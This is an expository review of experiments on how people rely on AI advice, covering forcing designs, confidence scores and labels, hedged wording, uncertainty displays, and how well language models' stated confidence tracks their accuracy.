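| Accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong suggestion | | 30% | 26% |

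Forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient to remove (p = 0.003), but not on its whole suggestion, which also included a replacement. They didn't significantly improve overall performance. When the AI was wrong, participants with forcing designs still did much worse than those with no AI.

Participants caught more of the AI's errors with forcing but were no more accurate overall, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice, though the increase was larger for wrong advice. Because the AI gave three right answers for every wrong one, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Forcing could still be useful where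 accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The ordinary display also made it possible to spot many of these errors by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. For example, a participant could notice that a plate held rice but the list didn't include it. Few people found the right ingredient, which suggests that they didn't make the comparison or didn't know which foods were high in carbohydrates.

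Making users answer first or wait makes it less of a shortcut to accept the AI's answer unchecked. Users who have already answered only have to compare their answer with the AI's, and users who must wait 30 seconds save no time by not thinking. But people who can't do the task won't gain much from being made to try.

Users rated these designs as more complex than the ordinary displays, with averages of 2.95 and 2.64 out of 5, respectively. They trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly so. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

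The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing cut acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mainly helps people who already do better at such tasks. The evidence for this is mixed. A significant drop in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The people who enjoyed mental effort more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others showed no clear preference.

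Because these designs take time and annoy some users, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A system could identify those cases partly by its own uncertainty. In this experiment, simply showing users a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly improve their performance over the explanation alone.

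## Confidence labels on puzzle answers: when they help and when they mislead

Users can read a confidence score in a second and don't have to remember anything to use it. If the scores are accurate, users can rely on the system when the score is high and on their own judgement when it is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people do this and whether their decisions improve as a result.

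### Guessing incomes with a confidence score

The researchers asked 72 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and for each fact, how many in ten people with that characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 decisions, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. Each time, they gave their own answer, chose between it and the AI's, and then learned which had been right.

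Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right on similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's accuracy. They drew eight of the 40 cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so uncertain predictions were far more common than in ordinary use. This sampling lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% to 75%. Participants on their own were right 65% of the time.

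People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its answer significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%. People who didn't see the scores relied on the AI about equally in all five confidence bands. Zhang and colleagues describe this improvement as trust calibration. The improvement appeared even among participants who had to hand over a decision without seeing the AI's answer.

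But the scores made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final decisions. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, though there are also good reasons to expect little or no gain.

### Why better-placed trust did not improve decisions

A confidence score can help by leading users to accept more of the AI's confident answers or fewer of its uncertain ones.

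People had little to gain from the AI's confident answers because they already agreed with most of them. If a person is right on 80% of the cases where the AI is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on only about a quarter of those cases, and the confidence score can change the outcome only when they disagree.

To benefit from the confidence scores, participants needed to be more accurate than the AI on its uncertain answers, but they were less accurate in every confidence band because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. If a participant had been right 65% of the time in every band, keeping her own answers in the lowest band, where the AI was right about 55% of the time, would have gained her 10 percentage points on a fifth of the cases, or two points overall. Low scores correctly indicated that the AI was less reliable, but participants who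 fell back on their own judgment were relying on something even less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues say the error boundaries of the person and the AI were aligned, meaning that both tended to be wrong on the same cases. To try to give some participants an advantage, they trained a second model without marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, and told them the AI lacked it. This changed neither how much people relied on the AI nor how well they did. The second model was almost as accurate as the first, so knowing the missing fact gave people little to add.

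Steyvers and Kumar report a more general result from 2022 that combining a person's predictions with an AI's can beat combining those of two people or two AIs, but only if the person and the AI are close enough in accuracy. The less their errors overlap, the larger the gap in accuracy can be. An accurate confidence score doesn't change either condition.

People can sometimes use confidence well. In another 2022 experiment that Steyvers and Kumar describe, participants considered the AI's confidence, their own confidence and the AI's overall performance, and came close to the best possible strategy. Their own confidence matters because someone who is right on only half of the difficult cases may know which half, and you can't tell that from their average accuracy.

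In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave nine people a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, with no confidence score. The researchers hoped the bars would look mixed when the AI was unsure. These participants relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels, like people who had seen only its answer. The sample was very small, but the result gives no reason to think that users can work out an AI's confidence from such a chart.

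### Calibrated and informative confidence

If an AI labels every answer "75% confident" and 75% of its answers are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users choose which answers to reject. To help with that, its confidence has to be informative, meaning higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Cognitive scientists call these properties metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that an AI can have either without the other. Users misread a poorly calibrated score, and a score with no sensitivity doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

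Suppose three AIs give the same answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. Each gets 57 of 60 easier questions and 18 of 40 harder ones right, for a total of 75. The user can't tell the two groups apart and, without help, would get 70% of each right.

| | Confidence on the 60 | Confidence on the 40 | Calibrated? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 75% | Yes | No |
| Model B | 95% | 45% | Yes | Yes |
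| Model C | 99% | 90% | No | Yes |

With model A, the user does best by accepting every answer, and the team gets 75 right. With model B, she accepts the 60 confident answers and does the other 40 herself, so the team gets 57 + 28 = 85 right. With model C, she will probably accept every answer if she takes the confidence numbers at face value, since even the lower number is well above her own accuracy of 70%. But if she learns that answers labeled "90%" are right less than half the time, she can treat model C like model B and also get 85.

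*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual ways of measuring the two properties. Expected calibration error summarises the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It is zero for models A and B. For model C, it is the gap in each group weighted by the group's size:

0.6 × |99 − 95| + 0.4 × |90 − 45| = 20.4 points

A common measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is 0.50 for model A and 0.82 for both B and C. A developer who reported only the calibration error would rank model A level with B and above C, even though A's confidence scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

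The user gets the ten extra right answers only if she is as good at the harder questions as at the easier ones. If she were right on only 45% of the harder ones, like the AI, she would get 75 right answers with either model. This is close to what happened with the income predictions.

### High, medium and low confidence on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when confidence labels are wrong. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering each puzzle, they saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a phrase in Italian that described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the puzzles. This made it much more accurate than the people it advised, since participants in a pilot study got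 only about 26% right, and guessing would give 20%.

On eight puzzles, right advice came with a high-confidence label and wrong advice with a low-confidence label. On seven, it was the other way round. The other five had a medium label. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

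The researchers also measured two biases, using the same kinds of cases as RSR and RAIR. Automation bias applies to puzzles where participants' first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It compares how often they ended up wrong with how often they kept the right answer. Conservatism bias applies to puzzles where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It compares how often they stayed wrong with how often they corrected themselves. Both measures are ratios, and a value above 1 means the harmful outcome was more common.

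| Puzzles | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matched | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Label mismatched | 0.46 | 6.29 | 0.25 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 0.27 |

Participants with right answers gave them up more often when wrong advice came with high confidence than when it came with low confidence, but they still usually kept them. When right advice came with low confidence, participants with wrong answers usually ignored it. Low confidence in right advice may therefore have done more harm here than high confidence in wrong advice. It also had more opportunities to do harm, because most first answers were probably wrong.

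Appropriate reliance has an unusual formula in this experiment. It counts four outcomes:

- a right final answer despite wrong advice
- a wrong first answer that the participant corrected after right advice
- right answers throughout, with the participant becoming more confident
- wrong answers throughout, with the participant becoming less confident.

The score of 0.47 therefore can't be compared with the appropriate reliance figures from the used-car experiment. Also, because each puzzle has five options, someone who correctly rejects wrong advice gets no credit under the first outcome unless she solves the puzzle herself.

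### One unreliable set of labels, sorted afterwards

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched labels well calibrated and the mismatched ones miscalibrated, but calibration can only be judged across many answers. If a perfectly calibrated AI gives ten answers at 80% confidence, about two should be wrong. Under the experiment's rule, those two confident errors would count as miscalibrated, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

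On the matched puzzles, anyone who accepted highly confident advice and rejected the rest would have judged the AI correctly every time. The same rule would have failed every time on the mismatched puzzles. No real system has a confidence signal as reliable as the one on the matched puzzles, and a system that did could use it to withhold its wrong answers.

Participants saw a single AI whose high and low confidence labels matched the correctness of its advice on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. The researchers split the puzzles into matched and mismatched groups for the analysis. Some numbers repeat in the table because wrong advice with a matched label is the same as wrong advice with low confidence, so both rows give an automation bias of 0.14. The main finding is that people follow high-confidence advice more than low-confidence advice, which helps them when the label happens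 to be right but gains them almost nothing when it is wrong.

This result doesn't establish whether developers should show confidence, because participants always saw a label. The five puzzles labelled "medium" are the closest substitute for puzzles with no label. Appropriate reliance on them was 0.43, slightly below the matched puzzles and far above the mismatched ones. The average across all matched and mismatched puzzles was about 0.37. On this rough comparison, correct labels helped a little but wrong ones hurt a lot, and participants would have done better if every label had said "medium".

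The comparison is only rough because the puzzles were different. Participants resisted wrong advice better with a medium label than with a low one, which is hard to explain as an effect of the labels and suggests that some puzzles were easier. The same problem affects the main result, because the narrow intervals around 20 points and 2 points reflect differences between the 184 people but not between the puzzles, of which there were only eight and seven. The gain also depends on how many puzzles in each group came with right advice, since wrong advice can hardly improve an answer. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order and the choice of puzzles may have affected the results, and recommend randomising the order and using probabilistic calibration in future. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign labels to each puzzle and give one group no labels.

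Participants rated the AI's help as more useful when it was highly confident (2.48 out of 4) than when it was not (1.87). Whether the label matched the advice mattered much less (2.21 versus 2.09). A developer seeking higher user ratings would therefore have an incentive to make a system sound confident.

Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This finding and the result from the mismatched puzzles can both be true. Users who reject too much good advice may benefit from exaggerated confidence, as long as it is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On the mismatched puzzles, the AI's stated confidence was higher when its answer was wrong.

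*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an exploratory study in which 210 people judged an AI's confidence and accuracy in a collaborative puzzle task. Signs of uncertainty could help only if they appeared in the right places. The model's own uncertainty estimates can be too unreliable for this, and using them as the signal could do more harm than good.

### Learning what a score is worth

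The user of model C could do as well as the user of model B if she learned that answers labeled "90%" were right only 45% of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can make this kind of correction.

The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The dots were no help, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was right half the time, and the only way to beat chance over 50 rounds was to learn what its confidence meant.

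Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The typical confidence figures below come from the settings the researchers used to generate the scores.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
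| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

All four versions were equally informative. Someone who knew the right cut-off, and which side of it to trust, could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time with any of them. The versions differed in what participants had to unlearn. In the overconfident version, participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, having learned to expect an error when the stated confidence was 50%.

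The reversed version was much harder. After 50 rounds, 44% of the participants still hadn't reached 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People seem able to learn that an AI exaggerates, but many struggle to accept that a more confident answer is more likely to be wrong.

Li and Steyvers model the learning with two quantities. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's belief that it is right, then

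log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in an answer at every level of confidence, and w is how strongly the participant responds to differences in confidence. If w is negative, the participant takes high confidence as a sign that the answer is wrong. At 50% confidence the last term is zero, so only b matters. Participants started with b at about 0.6, meaning they gave such answers a 65% chance of being right. In the overconfident group, b fell to −1.9, which lowers that chance to 13%.

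Both quantities change after each round in proportion to how surprised the participant is. For baseline trust, the rule is

new b = old b + learning rate × (outcome − v)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a participant in the overconfident group is 86% sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong. With the group's estimated learning rate of 0.46 for errors, her b falls by 0.46 × 0.86, or about 0.4. After right answers the rate was only 0.29, so trust fell faster after a surprise than it recovered. In the reversed group, those who learned the rule and those who didn't adjusted b at similar rates. They differed in how quickly they changed w.

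These results are encouraging for systems that are consistently overconfident, but the experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers far more clearly than users can expect from most systems, and participants got feedback within seconds. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. The bias was also the same in every round. If a system is overconfident about one group of patients and underconfident about another, a doctor who learns a single correction will apply it to both. Feedback would not have helped with the logic puzzles, because their labels followed no consistent rule.

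Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people can partly make up for a lack of feedback by judging an AI on cases where they are very confident of their own answer. If a doctor is certain that an X-ray shows a fracture and the AI is 95% confident that it doesn't, she has some evidence that the AI can be wrong even when it is that confident. This works best on cases she could have decided without the AI.

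Developers could help users notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who received this help could tell that an AI was overconfident or underconfident. Their average trust in its predictions then fell in both cases. The drop makes sense for the overconfident AI, but trust in the underconfident one also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42, even though it deserves more reliance than its confidence scores suggest. Participants seem to have treated any mismatch as a fault in the system instead of using it to correct the scores.

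### What to do when the AI is unsure

A user who reads a low confidence score correctly still has to decide what to do about it. In a preregistered experiment, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025, *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*) found that displays of uncertainty alone improved neither team performance nor participants' mental models of the AI, compared with showing only its recommendations.

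Another group saw the same kind of display with guidance on what people and the AI are each good at. These participants were significantly better at keeping to their own judgement when it was right, and overall team performance improved somewhat. In exploratory analyses, performance seemed to depend on the difficulty and type of case, not on participants' skill with numbers or familiarity with the display.

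The guidance gave participants a reason to think they would do better than the AI on a particular kind of case, which the income experiment did not. It resembles onboarding but covers the user's abilities as well as the system's. The weaker result for overall performance is a reason for caution, because people who become more willing to keep their own answers will also keep some wrong ones. Participants received the guidance along with the uncertainty display, so the guidance might also have worked without the display.

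Another approach, called conformal prediction, is for the AI to give a set of candidate answers that includes the right one in, say, 90% of cases, instead of a single answer with a percentage. The developer uses cases with known answers to find the highest probability cut-off that keeps the right answer at least 90% of the time. For each new case, the AI lists every option that meets the cut-off. If new cases resemble the earlier ones, the lists will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. A longer list indicates more uncertainty.

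A set of possible answers lets the user act on the AI's uncertainty by choosing among fewer options. Suppose a doctor would be right 60% of the time when choosing among five diseases, and 80% of the time when the AI has narrowed them to two that include the right one. If the AI's sets include the right disease 90% of the time, her accuracy with them would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. But if she never looks outside the set, she will be wrong whenever it omits the right disease.

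The 90% guarantee is also only an average over all cases. Like a single accuracy figure, it can hide a group of patients for whom the AI does much worse. A doctor who trusted the guarantee for those patients would often be choosing from a list that left out the right disease.

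## Confidence in chatbot answers: percentages, labels and hedged wording

Most chatbots answer without a confidence score or a list of alternatives, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this and whether the models' internal probabilities would be a better guide.

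### What readers can tell from the text

A language model generates text by giving each possible next word a probability, which chatbot users don't normally see. For multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each question with its four options and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. For short trivia answers, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true or false and recorded the probability of "true".

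In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
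| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates of the models' accuracy were further from the truth than the models' own confidence was. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

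Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions spread roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, which is probably worse than participants expected from a chatbot. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Longer answers and matched wording

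In a second experiment with 179 people, the explanations began with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Each explanation came in a long version, a short version, and a version with only the answer and the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long version and 34 for the short one.

Readers' estimates rose and fell with the stated confidence, as one would hope. They also rose with length, although the extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same scale as the table, readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data moderately favour there being no difference. (Both scores are close to guessing partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right.)

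Prompting a model to express doubt can also change what it writes about the subject. GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, but the low-confidence explanation included a spurious reason for doubt, that the carts might move in different directions. Some readers may have reacted to such reasons more than to the words "not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence p, according to two cut-offs:

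- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

They tested this rule without running a new experiment, by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit it, which should be about a third of the total. In this subset, both gaps were narrower for all three models than with the default explanations, though readers' calibration error generally remained higher than the models' own.

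This is good evidence that people can use confidence expressed in words, but weaker evidence of how much they would gain from it in practice. The participants had seen wording that was unrelated to the model's confidence. They might have learned to give the wording more weight if it had always matched the model's confidence and they had received some feedback.

On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's, but their choices were no more accurate in the subset with matched wording. Overall, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. As with the income predictions, people who correctly suspected an error didn't have a better answer.

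### First-person and impersonal doubt

Small differences in phrasing seem to affect how much people rely on a chatbot's wrong answers. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and others tested hedged answers to medical questions in 2024. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that in this study "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

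The first-person wording therefore seems to be a useful warning, at least on questions of this kind, as long as it doesn't also make people reject many right answers.

The difference may arise because the impersonal phrase does not specify what is uncertain, whereas "I'm not sure" can only refer to the answer itself. A patient who reads "there is uncertainty" about a treatment may conclude that doctors disagree and that the chatbot has given the best available answer. Developers would need to test the exact sentence they plan to use, since a paraphrase with the same literal meaning may have a different effect.

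### Percentages, labels and bubbles

Developers can also show confidence outside the text of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers in the design were wrong. The wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

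Some participants saw only the answer. Others saw one of these indicators with it:

- a label that read "high" or "low" confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with worded confidence, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check.

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, then learned whether the answer was right and gave some of the ratings again. The table lists the statistically significant differences between indicators in the first set of ratings.

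| Rating | Higher with | Lower with | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Confidence label | Percentage | 0.13 |
| Trust | Source icons | Percentage | 0.16 |
| Overall impression | Confidence label | Bubble | 0.13 |
| Overall impression | Source icons | Bubble | 0.20 |
| Overall impression | Source icons | Percentage | 0.18 |
| Enough information to judge accuracy | Sources with worded confidence | Bubble | 0.14 |

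These differences are all small, and none is measured against the plain answer. No two indicators differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answer was.

The comparisons also average over high and low confidence. If a percentage raised trust at 85% and lowered it at 30%, as a good indicator should, the two effects could cancel out and make the percentage look useless. Comparing people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence is more informative. The first group rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and the second rated it at 3.62. This difference is real but tiny, and it didn't vary significantly with the format, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a percentage conveys doubt better than a label or a sentence.

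These participants also gave right answers an average rating of 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. A low-confidence indicator lowered ratings about as much as an actual error did. Because it lowered them for right and wrong answers alike, the indicator helps only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

The topic affected trust about as much as the confidence indicator did. Participants trusted medical answers less than gardening answers (by 0.25 standard deviations) and mathematical answers (by 0.15), and they trusted gardening answers slightly more than mathematical ones (by 0.11). The gap in rated accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers didn't differ significantly between topics, although Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators were less effective on medical questions.

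Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust or overall impressions. Correctness then changed trust by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 before they knew. This result doesn't count against the indicators, because a forecast of whether an answer is right is useful only to people who don't yet know, and chatbot users usually have to decide without knowing.

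Trust fell more on average among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points, against 0.41). Warren and colleagues argue from such results that confidence indicators should be conservative, because people judge confident errors harshly. The larger drop may also reflect a higher starting point, since high confidence had raised participants' first ratings. Understating confidence can also lead people to reject right advice. On the logic puzzles, they usually ignored such advice when it came with a low-confidence label, even when their own answer was wrong.

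### What people think a percentage means

Warren and colleagues had first interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who saw mock-ups of answers with 85% and 30% confidence. They gave at least four readings of such a number:

- the chance that the answer was right
- the share of the answer that was accurate
- the share of the answer that came from the cited source, or how faithful it was to that source
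- a sign that the AI had already checked the answer.

Several people changed how they interpreted the AI's confidence during the interview. One said that if the AI was very confident, it must have "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to.

These readings lead to different behaviour. If a chatbot's confidence is well calibrated, 15 of every 100 answers marked "85%" will be wrong. Someone who reads the figure as a probability has reason to check important answers. Someone who thinks it means the answer has already been checked will accept all 15 errors. Someone who thinks 85% of the text is accurate may look for a faulty sentence in an answer that is entirely right. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but they do show that people can interpret the same percentage differently. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what the figure measures and where it comes from.

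Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment gave percentages the lowest trust ratings. This may not be a fault, because "85%" shows a chance of error that "high confidence" leaves out.

In the survey of 1,000 US users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of verifying an answer. Searching online and reading the chatbot's sources were much more common.

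The experiment measured only perceptions. Participants saw a single static exchange and didn't have to water a plant, take a drug or choose an answer. The results therefore can't show whether a difference of 0.15 points on a rating scale would lead anyone to check a dose before taking it, or whether people would learn over time that a particular chatbot's "85%" is too high.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

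A chatbot may be right about what a drug does and wrong about the dose, and a single percentage can't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show uncertainty for individual parts of an answer. Their 192 US participants, most of them university graduates and none in medical jobs, answered eight yes/no medical questions with the help of text from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. Before deciding, participants could follow links in the text or search the web.

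The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. The first saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with one figure for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The fourth saw the text with individual words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

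| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each step of the argument | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Shading the words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gain from agreeing with right answers and the loss from agreeing with wrong ones cancelled out. Explanations produced the same pattern on the beer reviews.

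Shading the less probable words in an answer is meant to show doubt, but it can make people more trusting. Most words in fluent text are probable, so even a wrong answer can have little shading, which may reassure readers. A word can also have a low probability simply because the sentence could have continued in several equally good ways.

People shown the diagram of arguments checked less than people shown no uncertainty information. They followed a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such a diagram as a substitute for checking.

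A more favourable interpretation is that people with the diagram seem to have skipped searches mainly where they didn't need them. They searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. Even so, they accepted as many wrong answers as people with no uncertainty display. Searching may not have helped much on such hard questions, since one participant who reported verifying carefully got only half of them right. On questions that a quick search could settle, a display that discouraged searching might do more harm.

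Both the whole-answer figure and the diagram made participants less confident in their own final answers, which was reasonable because about a third of those answers were wrong. But lower confidence didn't lead to better choices.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the three displays also looked different and used different estimates. The bar and the diagram showed figures that the model stated, while the shading was based on its word probabilities. To reproduce what current systems might show, Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers for the quality of these estimates. They also balanced the questions by correctness and level of uncertainty. If that made high uncertainty as common on right answers as on wrong ones, none of the displays could have helped people find the errors.

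### U-Lens: deciding what to check in a long answer

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and users may have time to check only a few. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks doubtful words, sentences and passages in the text, along with possible contradictions, and lists them in order of priority. When users select one, a card explains what may be wrong and suggests how to check it.

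For individual words, sentences and passages, the ranking comes from a small statistical model trained on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 AI answers. It uses signals recorded while the language model was writing to estimate the chance that facts support each piece. The priority score is

priority = 1 − estimated chance that the facts support it

The researchers tested U-Lens with 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each participant used U-Lens on one long answer and, on another, a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The task was to prepare the text for a teammate with only five checks available.

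| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Right judgements about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third wasn't. (The averages for the checks fit 16 participants better than 18, so they may leave out two people.) U-Lens helped participants choose what to check, but there is much less evidence that it helped them reach the right verdict. With U-Lens, they also reported less mental effort and wrote better notes for the teammate.

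Participants took U-Lens's main recommendation on how to check an item in 43 of 90 cases, so they didn't follow it blindly. But six of them worried that reading from one marked item to the next gave them a fragmented understanding of the text. One said there was "no way" he would verify an error in a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked.

The notes on hotel reviews and birds carried the same risk. The published outcomes cover the checks participants made and don't show how many errors remained in the text they passed on. U-Lens also combined finer marking, ranking, explanations and advice. A comparison with a bare ranked list would show whether the explanations add anything.

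### How well models' stated confidence tracks their errors

A confidence display can only be as accurate as the figures behind it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, prompted 11 models to state the probability that their answers were right. The questions included trivia, science, reading comprehension and logic. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

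The models were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic questions from the law-school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. A user who subtracted the average of nine points from every confidence figure would still trust the hard answers too much and the easy ones too little.

To study this within a single subject, the researchers had the models predict how long a person would live, given their sex and current age. The models also stated how likely their guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the real probabilities from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the real probability was about 10%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the real probability was 92%. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the real probability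 did.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had confidence much closer to their accuracy on this test. They averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. The 11 models, which include o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products.

There is little evidence on newer models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a September 2026 preprint by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence was informative, scoring 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek on a scale where guessing scores 0.50.

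These scores are much higher than readers managed with the older models' explanations, but they depend on only eight errors by one model and nine by the other. If DeepSeek had made one more error, with higher confidence than any of its right answers, its score would have fallen to about 0.86. Trivia is also a fairly easy test, and both models got more than 90% right.

The figures also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When they kept the answer the same but reworded the request for confidence, the stated figure changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For 4% to 9% of answers, the figure crossed an 80% cut-off, so the same answer could move from "high" to "medium" confidence because of a wording change that the user never sees.

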